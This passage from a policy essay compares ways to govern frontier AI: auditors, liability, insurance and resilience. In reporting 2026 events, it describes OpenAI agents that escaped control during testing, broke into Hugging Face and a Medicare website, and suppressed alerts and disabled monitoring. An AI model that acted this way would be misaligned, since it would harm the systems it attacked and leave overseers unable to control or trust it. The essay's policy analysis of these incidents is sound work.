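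Checking an auditor's work is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney's emissions against a fixed legal limit. Two competent evaluators may give a model different tests and so disagree about whether it is dangerous. Officials could still have a second team examine a random sample of models, and then ask the first team to explain any serious problems it missed.

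Private auditing still needs officials. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running an earlier version of the auditor programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Officials' power over auditors can also give them indirect power over developers. SB 813 tells the agency to consider suspending a verification organisation for any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity or competence. An official who wanted to hurt a developer could use this broad ground against an auditor that had passed the developer's models. If California makes audits compulsory, it should let auditors appeal suspensions quickly to a court.

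### Promises to let auditors in

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the executives as endorsing self-regulation over government oversight. The accord is not binding, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), so a company can drop its auditor without breaking any law.

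In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company instead of examining a model once it is finished. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. If done well, this could be more useful than a yearly audit, because an auditor who visits on one random day a year has only a one-in-four chance of being there during a given three-month training run.

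The attack on Hugging Face shows why timing matters, because it happened before OpenAI released the models involved. NPR reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An evaluator who could talk to those researchers might have learned this before July.

But a company that invites an evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees. METR said it had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, which made its results hard to interpret, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. If a company ends the arrangement, the evaluator can announce that it has left, if its contract allows, but this would only warn the public and would not stop the company's work.

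In his September order, Newsom asked whether California should require on-site verifiers, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. His experts then recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, to standards set by the state, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, officials could order it to shut the system down. The auditors would be private, but the scheme would rely on state power whenever a company resisted.

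Voluntary promises may still have some legal force. California is suing OpenAI for unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards. If the state wins, other companies will have reason to take their published promises seriously or, as under SB 53, to promise less.

### Why a lawsuit deters too little

Liability appeals to liberals because it lets a developer choose its own precautions. No official has to approve a model, and a company that causes no harm pays no damages. Liability may work better than a detailed rulebook when victims can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to compensate them, but it works badly for the largest disasters.

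Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a training run with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion in damage:

- Expected harm to everyone: 1% × $100 trillion = $1 trillion
- Most the company can expect to lose: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so they bear a hundredth of the expected harm. If a precaution cost $20 billion and halved the risk, it would save the public $500 billion on average but the company only $5 billion. A company that cared only about its shareholders would not pay for it. If the company expected $50 billion in profit from the run, it would go ahead without the precaution, because it would still gain about $40 billion on average after subtracting its shareholders' part of the harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell.

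Even the $10 billion overstates how much the law adds. A disaster that did $100 trillion of damage, close to a year of world output, would probably ruin the company whether or not anyone sued. Executives also have their reputations and lives to protect, which the calculation leaves out. But they may underestimate the risk, or believe that a more reckless rival will take that risk if they don't. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock accept that companies have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures, but argue that competition leads them to invest too little in safety.

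The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk before a catastrophe can bankrupt it. In the example above, the company would have to pay $1 trillion, which is everything it has. The idea works better for smaller risks. A 0.01 per cent chance of the same disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so if a developer could expect ten near misses over the same period, courts could add $1 billion to the damages for each.

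A jury would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. A developer would therefore rarely have to pay more than about $10 million in total for a near miss that cost its victim $1 million.

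Liability also requires the injured party to know whom to sue. Services Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare website only because OpenAI told it. A developer that kept quiet might never have faced a claim. Liability claims therefore often depend on incident reporting, even though the two look like alternatives.

The Californian case shows how hard it can be to get information from a developer that resists. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI did tell the attorney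 general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR says is more than the company had disclosed publicly. A judge can eventually punish a company that withholds documents, but four months after the attack the state was still asking for details.

The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct. This is much closer to regulation than a victim's claim for damages is, because the state brings the case and a judge may end up deciding how a laboratory tests its models, with less technical help than a specialist agency would have.

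### What insurers would need to know

Compulsory insurance could reduce the judgment-proof problem. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would inspect its clients, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. It would act as a private supervisor, and a developer that disliked one insurer could try another.

To set a price, the insurer has to estimate how often losses occur. Car insurers can do this because they see millions of drivers and many crashes. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their models change every few months. Five years without a disaster would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 45 per cent. Showing at the same confidence level that the annual risk was below 1 per cent would take about 300 disaster-free years.

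If insurers thought the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss was between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the fair annual premium could be anywhere from $10 million to $500 million. The developer probably knows more about its own near misses than the insurer does, and has a reason to hide them. A reporting law that covered all developers would give insurers better data, though they would still learn little from it about disasters unlike any on record.

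No private insurer could cover the worst case. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion in capital at the end of 2024, less than 1 per cent of a $100 trillion loss. Insurers normally rely on their clients not all having accidents at the same time, but one flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of companies on the same day.

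Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Insurers inspect the plants, but federal officials also inspect them and license every reactor. The law limits the industry's liability beyond the fund and leaves Congress to decide what else to do for victims. Under this arrangement, insurance pays for moderate accidents but has not replaced the regulator.

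### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society much as electricity did, over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. Their target is "nonproliferation", the policy of keeping powerful models in few hands. The argument has four main steps:

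1. Knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and costs are falling, so keeping models from people will require ever harsher controls.
2. Such controls concentrate power in the few companies and governments that keep access.
3. They also make society more fragile. If everybody depends on a few models, one flaw can harm everybody, and fewer people can study the models or build defences with them.
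4. Defences should therefore sit mainly downstream, at the places where an attacker would do harm.

Their example of a downstream defence is protection against phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive marketing email lacks the information to identify criminal senders, so making it refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and web browsers have more context and can stop the attack whoever wrote the message, without anyone having to read the user's conversations with the model.

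In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argues, like Heim, that defenders should use the "adaptation buffer", the time before a new capability becomes cheap. She describes this as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the capability from spreading.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about itself. Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compare AI resilience to making cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The comparison involves more government than they may have intended. States license drivers, register vehicles, test cars and require insurance, and seat-belt laws for adults are a classic example of paternalism. But the comparison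 does help their case in one way, because roads became safer largely without bans on powerful engines.

### How resilience fared in 2026

The resilience camp's best evidence comes from cybersecurity. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A browser's maker can fix such flaws and send the update to users worldwide without knowing who else was looking for them.

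Other systems take longer to fix. If owners repaired half of the remaining vulnerable machines every three months, a quarter would still be open to attack after six months, and about 6 per cent after a year. Open-weight models may follow the best private ones by only 6 to 12 months, so criminals would still find many targets. A hospital with old equipment and no security staff would probably be among the last to finish repairs.

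Access to the strongest defensive tools is also unequal. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber only to customers of a special programme, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions leave many defenders without the best tools. But a public release would have given attackers the same tool. A short period of restricted access seems sensible for a model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Toner's approach also needs such a delay, because without it there is no buffer to use.

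The Hugging Face attack is harder to fit into either argument. The buffer is supposed to protect people while only a few responsible companies have a capability. In July, OpenAI, one of those companies, lost control of its own agents, and Hugging Face had no time to prepare because nobody outside OpenAI could have known what the unreleased models would do. The attack also weakens the claim that slow adoption gives society time. Hospitals and banks may need years to reorganise their work around AI, but an agent can attack them before they finish.

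Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary engineering would have contained the agents. They favour monitoring, automatic shut-offs and limits on what an AI system can access, and OpenAI's testing environment evidently lacked adequate controls of this kind. This is a good reply, but only the developer can install such controls. The Associated Press also reports that OpenAI found agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Outsiders need an auditor, an inspector or a duty to report to know whether the controls still work.

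The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that current AI models can design working viral genomes and answer questions about laboratory problems better than human virologists. An amateur would still need a laboratory and materials, but the institute warns that some fields may be "offense-dominant", meaning defences cannot arrive in time.

The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval. Health organisations now hope to cut that to 100 days. If an engineered virus had infected 100 people when scientists identified it, and infections doubled every four days, then without other measures they would double 25 times and pass three billion before anyone received the vaccine. People would change their behaviour long before then, but the calculation shows why a fast response is not enough.

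Some defences can be prepared in advance and work against any virus. Governments can stockpile good masks, improve ventilation in public buildings and test sewage for unfamiliar genetic material. They don't need to know who is training a model to do any of this, and testing a whole city's sewage doesn't identify individuals. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse dangerous sequences, but they then have to check their customers. This is a know-your-customer rule for laboratories instead of data centres, and it affects more scientists than a register of chip buyers would.

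Resilience helps least against a harm that is permanent the first time it happens, such as an AI system that escapes human control and cannot be stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a catastrophe speculative, because a system would need power in the real world and people can withhold it. Inspecting laboratories to prevent it would sacrifice some liberty for little benefit if they are right, but resilience measures such as better email filters and masks will not help if they are wrong. The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI systems could gain power. Evidence from 2026 gives some support to those who expect it to be fast, but does not settle the matter.

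Open access may also spread power less than its supporters hope. The Institute for Progress warns that if AI takes over more of the research at a leading company, the models the company uses internally could become far more capable than those it sells. That would concentrate power even if no official had restricted access, and the public might not know how large the gap was.

### What each route still needs from the state

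Resilience can replace some monitoring. A patched browser or a well-ventilated school protects people from attackers whom nobody has identified, so every such defence reduces what officials need to know. Resilience does not necessarily mean a smaller government. The Institute for Progress addresses its resilience proposals to federal security and health agencies, which would have to spend public money, but buying masks does not require the government to read anyone's messages. Defenders also need early warning of new capabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

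Liability can replace advance inspection when whoever caused the harm can be identified and can afford to pay for it, which is probably true of most AI harms. For larger harms, liability must be combined with compulsory insurance or direct rules, and for hidden harms, with compulsory disclosure. Insurance also depends on records that developers will not share fully unless they have to.

Private auditors can replace state inspectors, but they cannot replace the state's authority. A law could require the audit, have officials choose the auditor at random, and pay the auditor from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The auditor would send the state a short statement of whether the developer had met the standard, along with any serious danger it found, and could keep everything else confidential. Officials would see far less than if they inspected the developer themselves, and the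 developer could not avoid an unfavorable finding by choosing a more lenient auditor.
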